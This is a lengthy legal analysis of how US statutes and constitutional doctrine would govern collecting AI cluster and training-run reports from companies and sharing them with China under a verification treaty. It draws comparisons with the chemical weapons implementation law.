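The Treasury recently exempted American companies from the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires many companies to tell the department who owns them. Congress passed the act as part of a defense bill, which it enacted over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not penalize American companies for failing to report, and later that month it issued the exemption by rule. It relied on a clause that lets the Secretary exempt types of company if their reports would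 not serve the public interest. Congress can avoid that outcome in an AI statute by leaving out such a clause, or by allowing exemptions only for reasons listed in the statute.

Congress has less control over a simple refusal to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion. Trump used this discretion in January 2025. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. A reporting statute could reduce this risk by setting dates on which the agency must collect declarations and certify to Congress that it has done so. Courts are more willing to order an agency to take a specific step required by statute than to supervise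 its enforcement in general, although someone with legal standing would still have to sue.

A reporting duty is also vulnerable because BIS needs funds from Congress every year. Congress can leave a duty in place but forbid an agency to spend money enforcing it. Since 2014, for example, it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs. A shutdown can also temporarily interrupt work that Congress supports. Under a permanent statute, companies would still have to keep their records and file on time during a shutdown, and BIS could read the reports when its staff returned. But if the duty rested on the Defense Production Act and the Act lapsed, companies might dispute that they had to file at all.

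If an AI statute required reports only while a treaty was in force, a president could also end the reports by withdrawing from the treaty. Recent presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Constitution allows this. Congress could preserve the reporting duty by requiring companies to report to BIS whether or not the treaty was in force, and making only the transfer of data abroad depend on the treaty. The United States would then still have the data if a later president wanted to rejoin.

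Congress cannot draft a law that forces an unwilling president to run a program well, but a treaty adds a pressure that the Corporate Transparency Act lacked. China would notice a missing US declaration within weeks and could withhold its own. A president who valued the Chinese data would have to weigh that loss, and one who did not would probably withdraw from the treaty anyway.

Congress could settle part of the question within days, because its next renewal of the Defense Production Act will determine how long section 705 continues and whether it keeps the words "or appropriate, in his discretion". A court could settle another part by ruling on what the two-year clause means during a lapse. A duty under a separate statute would depend on which version of the FRONTIER Act the next Congress takes up, and particularly on whether that version requires Commerce to collect reports or only permits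 it to. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so it will be possible to test no later than then whether any such duty can outlast the president who first enforced it.

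## Whether company data could be passed to another government

A reporting duty would do little for a treaty partner if BIS could not share the reports, even if the duty outlasted several presidents. Suppose an American company tells BIS that it owns a cluster of 102,000 H100 chips in northern Virginia, just above the threshold in the 2024 proposed rule. Chinese officials want the number and the address to check what American diplomats have told them. Several federal laws, none written with an AI treaty in mind, already restrict what BIS can do with that report.

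### The criminal law on trade secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information "to any extent not authorized by law". It covers trade secrets, confidential statistics and information about a company's operations and apparatus, so it would probably cover the chip count. An employee who breaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act makes no exception for recipients who promise secrecy or work for another government.

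A BIS official would therefore need another law authorizing the transfer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, has been fairly generous about what counts as authorization. Its *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981) concluded that a general authorization is enough and that the law need not mention the particular disclosure. An agency's regulation can also supply the authority, provided the statute behind it lets the agency waive confidentiality. The office's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) allowed a housing finance regulator to share companies' proprietary data with other federal regulators.

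The office was stricter in 1980. According to a summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*, the office advised that an executive order on reducing paperwork did not authorize the federal road safety agency to give protected business information to a separate commission. A President who signed an AI agreement and simply ordered BIS to cooperate with China might face the same objection. A self-executing treaty could itself authorize the transfer, but under *Medellín* a non-self-executing one would be a weaker basis.

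Prosecution would be unlikely if the President had ordered the transfer. The Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, a guide for prosecutors, requires proof that the employee knew that law, regulation or official policy forbade disclosing the information. A lawsuit by the company is more likely. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself but can ask a court to review an agency's disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act. However, the company would have to learn of the transfer in time, and the Trade Secrets Act does not require anyone to warn it.

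### What an outsider could request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a foreign citizen, request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption, reproduced in the FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a newspaper had asked how much each grocery store received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. Nobody has to show that release would cause competitive harm. *Supreme Court Weighs In On Protecting Trade Secrets and Confidential Information* (Sheth and Milewski, 2019) argues that the decision strengthened the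 government's position against requests for such information.

The Virginia chip count would probably meet that test, but the address might not. Companies often announce their largest data centers and need local permits and power connections to build them. If the company had already publicized the site, BIS would have no good reason to withhold its location from a reporter or a Chinese diplomat.

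The exemption lets BIS refuse public requests for facts that are still private, but it neither forbids nor authorizes sharing those facts confidentially with another government.

### Section 705's own confidentiality clause

Section 705 has its own confidentiality rule, subsection (d) in the U.S. Code. It bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential, or that a company has asked him to keep confidential, unless he determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* makes every survey answer confidential automatically and lets the Under Secretary who heads BIS decide on exceptions.

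BIS relied on this clause in 2024, when it promised in a proposed rule in the Federal Register that everything companies submitted would have "all the protections" of subsection (d). The exception in that subsection would also have applied. BIS did not discuss giving the reports to other governments, so a company could not have told from the rule whether its cluster report might be passed to the Chinese government.

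The first transfer, from BIS to the State Department, appears lawful. In 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel studied a clause in export control law worded almost exactly like subsection (d), except that it referred to the "national interest" instead of the national defense. The office read it as a ban on public release that left Commerce free to share records with other federal agencies. The office's *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984* (1985) reached a similar conclusion about shipping companies' agreements. Section 705 also once contained a separate paragraph, repealed by Congress in 1992, that barred officials from disclosing certain price-control records even "to another Federal agency". That wording suggests that the main clause never barred sharing between agencies.

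### Whether the national defense exception covers a rival

The government's best argument for the next transfer, from the State Department to China, is that subsection (d) does not limit who may receive the information. The President could determine that withholding American cluster data would deprive the United States of the matching Chinese data, which defense planners need. Under the 1981 opinion, he could make one determination for a whole class of records, so a single document could cover every cluster report. The opinion also treated such a determination as enough to satisfy the Trade Secrets Act.

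The government could also rely on the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning in the opinion that the power to release information to the public includes the smaller power to give it to selected recipients. If the President could lawfully publish the Virginia figure, Chinese officials could read it. It would be strange if he could not give it to them in confidence, which would harm the company less.

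A company could answer that the opinion dealt only with American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A federal agency that receives records from another under the Paperwork Reduction Act becomes subject to the same secrecy rules and penalties as the agency that sent them, but a Chinese ministry would not. The legislative history quoted in the opinion also helps the company, because several members of Congress wanted the export clause to protect American exporters from foreign competitors. Those remarks concerned a different statute, but a judge might doubt that Congress was less worried about foreign rivals when it wrote a clause about defense.

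Other provisions in the same chapter of the U.S. Code expressly permit sharing data with foreign governments. A newer provision on investments that raise security concerns, *Exemption from disclosure*, lets the responsible Secretary give companies' filings to the government of an "ally or partner" when national security requires it. The section on reviews of foreign investment contains a similar permission. Subsection (d) has no such permission, and neither does a matching clause in the part of the Code on the armed forces. The company would argue that Congress knew how to authorize foreign sharing and chose not to here. Even under the newer provision, China would probably not count as an "ally or partner", since signing an arms control treaty with a rival does not make it a partner in the usual sense.

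The government could reply that the newer provision also has a broad exception for disclosures in the national security interest, and that the exception in subsection (d) permits the same disclosures. But if the broad exception already covered foreign governments, Congress would have had little reason to add a separate one for allies.

The exception probably allows a narrow transfer to China, chiefly because judges are reluctant to second-guess a President on defense. The transfer would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the President made the determination himself, because he has two protections from judicial review that BIS's Under Secretary lacks. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the President, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts generally cannot review how he uses discretion a statute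 gives him.

A determination that named the facts, the recipient and the Chinese data expected in return would be fairly strong. One that covered all of BIS's files would be much weaker, because nobody could plausibly claim that withholding a description of how American companies guard their model weights harmed national defense. The next president could withdraw either one.

### How the chemical weapons statute handles the transfer

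Congress avoided this dispute when it wrote the CWC Implementation Act. Section 404 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) exempts companies' confidential business information from public requests, but officials "shall" provide it to the OPCW's staff or to other member states on the Convention's terms. The transfer is therefore authorized by law under the Trade Secrets Act, and nobody has to make a finding about national defense.

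China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. The OPCW may disclose certain confidential information from declarations to member states that ask for it, according to BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, part 718 of the chemical rules. US law therefore already allows some data from American companies to reach Chinese officials through a treaty body.

Part 718 lists 13 kinds of confidential business information, including prices, research data, plant design and any operating result that reveals the type or quantity of chemicals a plant used. A company does not have to mark most of this information, because BIS has already identified the confidential fields on its forms. To protect anything else, the company must identify the item in a cover letter and explain how disclosure would be likely to cause competitive harm. During an inspection, plant staff must point out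 confidential information to the American escorts, who arrange how to mark and handle it. An AI version of the list could substitute chips and training operations for chemicals.

The United States then assigns the data one of the OPCW's three confidentiality levels, "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected". US policy is to designate all facility information in declarations as "protected" and some of what inspectors see as "highly protected". Other governments must store the information according to its level. Inspectors must keep it secret while they work for the OPCW and for five years afterwards. Many AI training methods would lose their value within that period, but the layout of a data center could stay sensitive for longer.

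An American official who knowingly leaks this information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act or section 705. The government may disclose it outside the treaty if it decides that doing so is in the national interest. President Clinton's 1999 order gave that decision to the State Department, working with other departments. State must normally give the company 30 days' notice and a hearing if it objects, and must announce its decision at least ten days before the release. Companies have no right to such notice before their declarations go to the OPCW.

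An AI statute should not copy the part of section 404 that requires officials to give companies' information to other federal agencies for the enforcement of "any other law". Environmental officials are not allowed to join an OPCW inspection, but this provision lets them obtain the plant's confidential data afterwards. AI developers would report more freely if Congress banned this sharing or limited it to serious crimes.

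The table follows the Virginia report through each system.

| How the government obtained the report | What must happen before it goes abroad | Whether a Chinese official could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The company volunteered it | The company agrees, or another law authorizes the transfer | Usually only with the company's consent |
| BIS demanded it under section 705 | The President or BIS finds that withholding it harms national defense | Possibly, but the company might sue |
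| A state collected it | Nothing, because no state transparency law requires a report on clusters | No |
| Congress required it in a statute like the chemical one | State sets the level of protection and sends it | Yes, under the treaty's secrecy rules |

### What a company can do after a leak

Section 103 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act (22 U.S.C. § 6713) sets out a six-step procedure for a company to seek compensation from the United States if treaty officials expose its secrets.

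1. The company notifies the State Department that it intends to sue. It must do this at least a year before it files the claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears demands for money from the government. The year does not count toward the deadline for suing.
2. During that year, State pursues whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate.
3. If these fail, the company files its claim. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, the rule that normally protects it from lawsuits.
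4. The company presents enough evidence to support a finding that an OPCW official or inspector took or divulged its proprietary information without authorization. The court considers how valuable, significant and available the information was, how far it depended on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.
5. The burden of proof then moves to the government, which must disprove the claim or pay.
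6. The government tries to recover its money. It can sue an inspector's home country if the inspector acted on that country's behalf. The Act imposes sanctions of at least ten years on the people responsible and on foreign companies that knowingly helped them, and at least five years on governments that did the same. The President can waive the sanctions on governments if he certifies that national security requires it.

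No company's claim under section 103 appears to have led to a published decision. Inspectors may have kept companies' secrets, but a company might also have settled during the year of diplomacy or decided it could not prove who was responsible. The President's annual report to Congress on inspections would be the best place to look for complaints that never reached a court.

The procedure would suit AI developers less well. A training technique can lose much of its value during the year the company has to wait. AI companies also often develop similar methods independently, so a rival's new model would be poor evidence of a leak. A fingerprint hidden in each copy of a report, such as a harmless difference in wording, might reveal which recipient leaked it.

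The U.S. Code's *Patents and technical information* lets owners seek compensation if the government discloses their protected information while providing foreign assistance. That right would not help a company under an AI treaty with China, because verification is not foreign assistance.

### When the company speaks to inspectors itself

Inspections could cause a company to violate export controls, a risk that written declarations mostly avoid. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company "exports" controlled technology if it reveals that technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the United States. An engineer in Virginia who explained to a Chinese inspector how the company had designed a custom AI chip could be exporting chip technology to China. Letting the inspector examine equipment can also count as an export if it reveals controlled technology. A willful violation can bring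 up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than a company would face for refusing the inspection under a statute like the one for chemical weapons inspections.

A data center's address and chip count would rarely qualify as controlled technology, because they do not explain how to make or operate anything. Detailed network designs and chip specifications might qualify. The status of model weights has been less settled, since Commerce adopted a control on some of them in January 2025 and announced that May that it would rescind the rule. If the data center did military work, the State Department's separate arms export rules could also apply.

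The executive branch could solve much of this problem without Congress. BIS writes the export regulations and already exempts some items sent to the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency for their inspections. It could add an exemption for a list of facts that companies may give to AI inspectors. The list should exclude chip designs and model weights, because inspectors could confirm how many chips a company owned without them. American escorts could also answer technical questions on the company's behalf, so its engineers would not have to judge on the spot what they could lawfully say.

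### What a private commission would receive

The two governments might discuss doubts about compliance in a private commission. The United States and the Soviet Union created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission, which could publish its proceedings only if both sides agreed. If China thought the Virginia cluster had more than 102,000 chips, it could raise the question there without accusing anyone in public.

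American officials could classify much of what China told them. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, covers what a foreign government provides in confidence and presumes that leaking it would damage national security. Officials could also classify a table of all American clusters, even if no single entry was secret, because the combination might show an attacker which sites mattered most. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company could normally still talk about its own data center.

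Classification would keep the commission's records from the public, but it would not authorize American officials to give the company's figures to China. They would still have to comply with the Trade Secrets Act and section 705, and they would need approval to release classified information to a foreign government.

Classification could also leave a company unable to prove a leak. Employees without security clearances could not read what the Chinese delegation had said about their company's cluster, and in court the US government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a company's lawyers obtain clearances and read the passages about the company.

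### A clause for an AI statute

Congress would have to choose between allowing the transfer and requiring it. A treaty partner would want it required, because a new president could not lawfully ignore the requirement. The requirement would be safer for companies if it covered only a short, closed list of facts. The clause below omits test results and descriptions of security, which could help an attacker, and leaves incidents to a separate provision with a faster deadline. It would be accompanied by a right to compensation like the one in section 103.

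> Notwithstanding section 1905 of title 18, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, or any other law, the Secretary of State shall give each party to the agreement only these facts: the location of each declared cluster, the number and type of its chips, and the dates and total operations of each declared training run. The Secretary shall do so only while that party supplies the same facts about its own clusters and keeps American facts secret as the agreement requires. These facts are exempt from public disclosure under section 552 of title 5. No export license is required for a transfer under this section, or for a company to confirm the same facts to an authorized inspector.

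## What the Constitution allows

Even if Congress wrote a clear statute letting officials collect, inspect and pass on AI data, a company could ask a court to strike it down. The company could argue that Congress had no power to pass the statute or that inspections were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment. It could also argue that compulsory reports violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, or that giving its trade secrets to another government took its property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires.

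A treaty would not defeat arguments based on individual rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), military courts had tried two American civilians for killing their husbands, who were servicemen stationed abroad. The government defended the trials partly by citing agreements with the host countries. The Supreme Court ruled for the women, and four justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution's limits. If the United States promised China access to American data centers, inspectors' entry would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

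### Congress's power to pass the law

Congress can legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution, but a treaty can widen the range of subjects it may regulate. In 1913, Congress passed a law protecting migratory birds, which two federal judges held unconstitutional. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to block the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), reasoning that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws necessary and proper to implement it.

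The main modern challenge to that rule arose from a prosecution under the criminal part of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a friend who had had a child with Bond's husband. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn Bond's conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the Act to cover a purely local assault, so they did not need to reconsider *Holland*.

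Justices Scalia and Thomas would have gone further. In their view, the Constitution lets Congress help the President make treaties, for example by paying for negotiators, but gives it no new power to implement them. Justice Alito thought treaties themselves could cover only matters of legitimate international concern. An agreement on AI systems that can attack computers in other countries would probably meet Alito's test, but under Scalia and Thomas's view, Congress would need another source of power to implement it.

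Congress can rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce, which prosecutors had disclaimed in *Bond v. United States*. AI developers buy chips from other states and sell their services nationwide. If a company trained a model only for its own use, the government could cite *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for themselves, because it could affect the national market. The commerce power would also support a statute passed before any treaty existed.

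Opponents can cite a 2024 ruling on another reporting law, the Corporate Transparency Act. A federal judge in Alabama held that Congress lacked the power to pass it, partly because forming a company is not in itself commerce. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025. The objection would also be weaker against an AI statute, since running 100,000 chips is plainly an economic activity.

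### Reports and subpoenas

The government has wide constitutional power to demand information from companies. After the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, it required them to report how they were complying. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the demand. The Court held that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, provided it has authority over the subject, makes its demand reasonably definite and asks for relevant information. *Morton Salt* fits treaty reporting unusually well because a verifier wants the same assurance about training runs.

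The Supreme Court has also allowed the government to require regular reports about other people's business. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it upheld requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act and Treasury rules that banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000, partly because the banks were parties to the transactions they reported. By the same logic, Congress could require a cloud company to report a customer's training run above 10^26 operations. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty could raise serious questions about privacy.

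In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked a city law that required home-rental websites to submit data every month on every listing in the city. The judge found it likely that such sweeping demands were unreasonable searches. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials demanded the complete logs of every job on its cluster, but it would have trouble making that argument against a quarterly form covering the number of chips and the size of a few very large runs.

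A company can't refuse to report on the ground that the answer would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers people but not corporations. But a court might object if officials could demand records on the spot and punish any delay. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. An AI statute that required companies to produce training logs on request should let them challenge the request in court before any penalty applies.

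### Site visits

Officials normally need a warrant to inspect a business without its consent. In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held unconstitutional a statutory provision that let federal safety inspectors enter workplaces without a warrant.

However, the Court made the warrant easy to obtain. The inspector needs only specific evidence of a violation or a neutral plan for choosing sites, such as a schedule based on the risks in each industry. A plan to visit every declared AI cluster once a quarter would qualify as neutral because it would leave officials no discretion to single out a company. Officials can ask for the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

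The CWC Implementation Act requires officials to get a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refuses entry. *Barlow's* suggests that Congress could set a lower standard for AI and require only an administrative warrant. Officials could support the warrant with specific evidence, such as satellite pictures and power records suggesting that a warehouse held an undeclared cluster. A company would object that officials were really looking for evidence of a crime, for which courts require the criminal standard. Congress could meet part of that objection by treating a missed declaration as a civil violation and limiting how prosecutors could use the findings.

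### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because the owner of a closely regulated business has less reason to expect privacy. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to regulate it. The statute must also give owners some of the protection of a warrant by notifying them that inspections will occur and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

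In *Patel*, the Court counted only four industries that it had ever treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because they did not pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare and the many rules they had to follow were ordinary ones. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that hotels had been closely regulated for centuries and that the majority was treating the list of four as if it were complete.

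AI developers could argue that their industry is lightly regulated even compared with hotels. No federal license is required to train a model, and the state transparency laws mostly let developers choose their own safety measures. The government's best answer comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about inspections of stone quarries. The Court said that an industry's long history of regulation could not be the only test, because inspectors would then need warrants for new and very dangerous industries such as nuclear power. Officials could compare AI with nuclear power by citing the risks the companies themselves describe, including models that might help someone build a biological weapon.

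A court would probably reject the comparison to reactors today, because Congress has regulated AI in far less detail. It might accept the comparison if Congress licensed large clusters and set rules for operating them. But negotiators would gain little by relying on it, because officials would have at most 15 companies to inspect and could get a warrant for each visit with little effort. If a judge took two days to issue a warrant for a 29-day training run, inspectors could still monitor the run for 27 days.

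### Foreign inspectors and permanent monitors

The use of foreign inspectors raises another constitutional objection. During the debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, the law professor John Yoo argued that its inspectors would exercise federal power without having been appointed as federal officers. The usual reply is that foreign inspectors only observe and report, while American officials obtain and enforce the warrant. An AI statute would be easier to defend against this objection if it kept those roles separate and gave foreign inspectors no power to issue orders.

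A regulation that gives outsiders access to private land can also be a taking of property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organizers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and required compensation, but said that lawful searches and ordinary health and safety inspections are not takings. Routine visits to data centers should qualify for that exception if American officials carry them out under a warrant, though a company might argue that an inspection under an agreement with China is not an ordinary safety inspection.

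Requiring companies to host permanent monitoring equipment would be legally riskier. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to accept cable television boxes and wires on their buildings. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking, however small. It also suggested that the result might differ if the law required landlords to provide the equipment, because they would then own it. Congress could therefore require AI companies to buy and install approved monitors instead of hosting a treaty body's device.

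The Fourth Amendment problem would remain. In 2023 a federal appeals court set aside a Commerce Department rule requiring charter-fishing boats to carry a device that reported their position every hour. The court thought the device raised serious Fourth Amendment concerns that the department had not properly addressed. A monitor that reported only a cluster's total operations would be easier to defend than one that recorded each customer's activity.

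### When a report counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that makes someone deliver a particular message. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary, and few laws pass this test. Courts are more lenient when the speech is commercial, such as an advertisement or information about a product.

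*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set the most lenient test. Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised no legal fees unless the client won but did not mention that losing clients might owe other costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement to disclose this. It said that states may require advertisements to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

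The Court narrowed this test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centers' own, and involved a highly controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

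California required large social media companies to tell its attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that these reporting duties probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. A law that made AI developers say whether their models were politically biased would face the same difficulty.

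### Why a confidential factual report might be different

Requiring a company to tell BIS privately how many chips it owns differs from making it put the government's words in its advertisements or endorse an opinion. Two federal appeals courts have relied on that distinction, in decisions that the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) describes. One decision upheld a tax form for reporting large cash payments. In the other, *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement that investment managers tell the SEC every quarter which securities they controlled. The court considered only the reports to the SEC, not their publication, and applied a test close to the lenient one used for ordinary business rules.

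*Full Value Advisors* is the best compelled-speech precedent for treaty reporting because it concerned quarterly reports to a federal agency about a company's holdings. The case would matter more if Congress adopted Representative Davidson's amendment, which would send challenges under the Defense Production Act to the court that decided the case.

Keeping disclosures confidential does not guarantee that a law requiring them will survive a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online companies write reports on how their services might harm children. The state argued that the law did not unconstitutionally compel speech because the reports were confidential. The court disagreed because the companies had to form and express opinions about which content was harmful.

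In *Stolfi*, drug makers challenged an Oregon law that required them to explain certain price increases. The Ninth Circuit saw "several compelling reasons" to stop presuming that every compulsory report to the government needs strict scrutiny. But it upheld the law on the narrower ground that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers useful information about drugs on sale. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial state interest without burdening more speech than necessary. Judge Bea dissented on this point, arguing that companies' reasons for their prices were not commercial speech.

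If reports count as commercial speech because they help customers, a secret treaty report about a data center may not qualify, since no customer will read it. A court that presumes strict scrutiny for other compelled speech could then treat a requirement to list chips confidentially more harshly than a requirement to publish drug prices. The Ninth Circuit noticed that the long-standing tax form on which charities report their finances might likewise fail a strict test. The government could still argue that preventing an AI disaster and obtaining a rival's data are compelling interests, and that a short factual form is the least intrusive way to serve them.

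The court gave clearer limits in November 2026, when it ruled on a challenge by business groups to California's climate disclosure laws. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they bought, because these were facts about their own operations that mattered to investors. It held that the state probably could not make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers. It also found that the state likely could not require them to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, because they would have to make subjective predictions on a contested political issue.

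Applied to AI, these cases suggest which questions a statute should ask.

| What the company reports | Closest precedent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chips, clusters and training runs | Quarterly securities reports; direct emissions | Probably lawful |
| Results of tests it has already done | Drug cost data in *Stolfi* | Probably lawful if the form asks for results instead of opinions |
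| A customer's training run | Bank reports, but also suppliers' emissions | Uncertain in the Ninth Circuit |
| Its opinion of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports; reports on harm to children | Open to serious challenge in the Ninth Circuit |

California's SB 53 mainly requires material in the second and fourth rows. A federal requirement to report hardware counts, which SB 53 omits, would therefore be easier to defend under the Constitution than a copy of the state's duty to describe catastrophic risks. The climate ruling is preliminary, and when it was issued either side could still ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review it.

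### The xAI lawsuit and the drug-pricing petition

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the most important pending challenge to an AI disclosure law. In December 2025 it sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains personal information. As Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act* explains, xAI claims that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague to follow.

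Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for the government to meet. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had gathered evidence, but that it had not yet shown it was likely to win.

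The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the company's case and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosure. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

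No company appears to have sued over SB 53, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could endanger it and the New York and Illinois laws. They worry most about the speech claim, because a ruling that applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013 could be used against almost any disclosure law. A ruling on vagueness or trade secrets would probably do less damage to other laws.

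The Supreme Court could change the law described here. The drug makers asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists the petition as pending. On 22 June 2026 the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70 to 75 percent of cases after such a request. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which favors limits on business regulation, wants the justices to strike down the Oregon law. According to Morgan, xAI warned in a brief that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would let a state demand any information it thought consumers might find interesting.

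The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues, by contrast, that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Its argument would do more to protect requirements for public summaries, such as those under AB 2013, than requirements for confidential reports. The better defense of treaty reporting is that companies have long had to give regulators facts about their operations without each form being treated as a statement of belief.

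### Trade secrets as property

Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it destroys their value. The Supreme Court established this in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret health and safety data to register its pesticides. Federal law let the agency disclose some of the data to the public and use it to assess competitors' products.

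The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Whether disclosure could be a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with the permitted uses and disclosures stated in advance | No |

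Under this rule, Congress could greatly reduce the risk of claims by stating in advance exactly which facts would go to a treaty partner. A company that built a cluster after that could hardly say it had expected the chip count to stay secret from China. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AB 2013 covers models released before it was enacted, which could strengthen a claim that the state is changing the rules for secrets developers already had.

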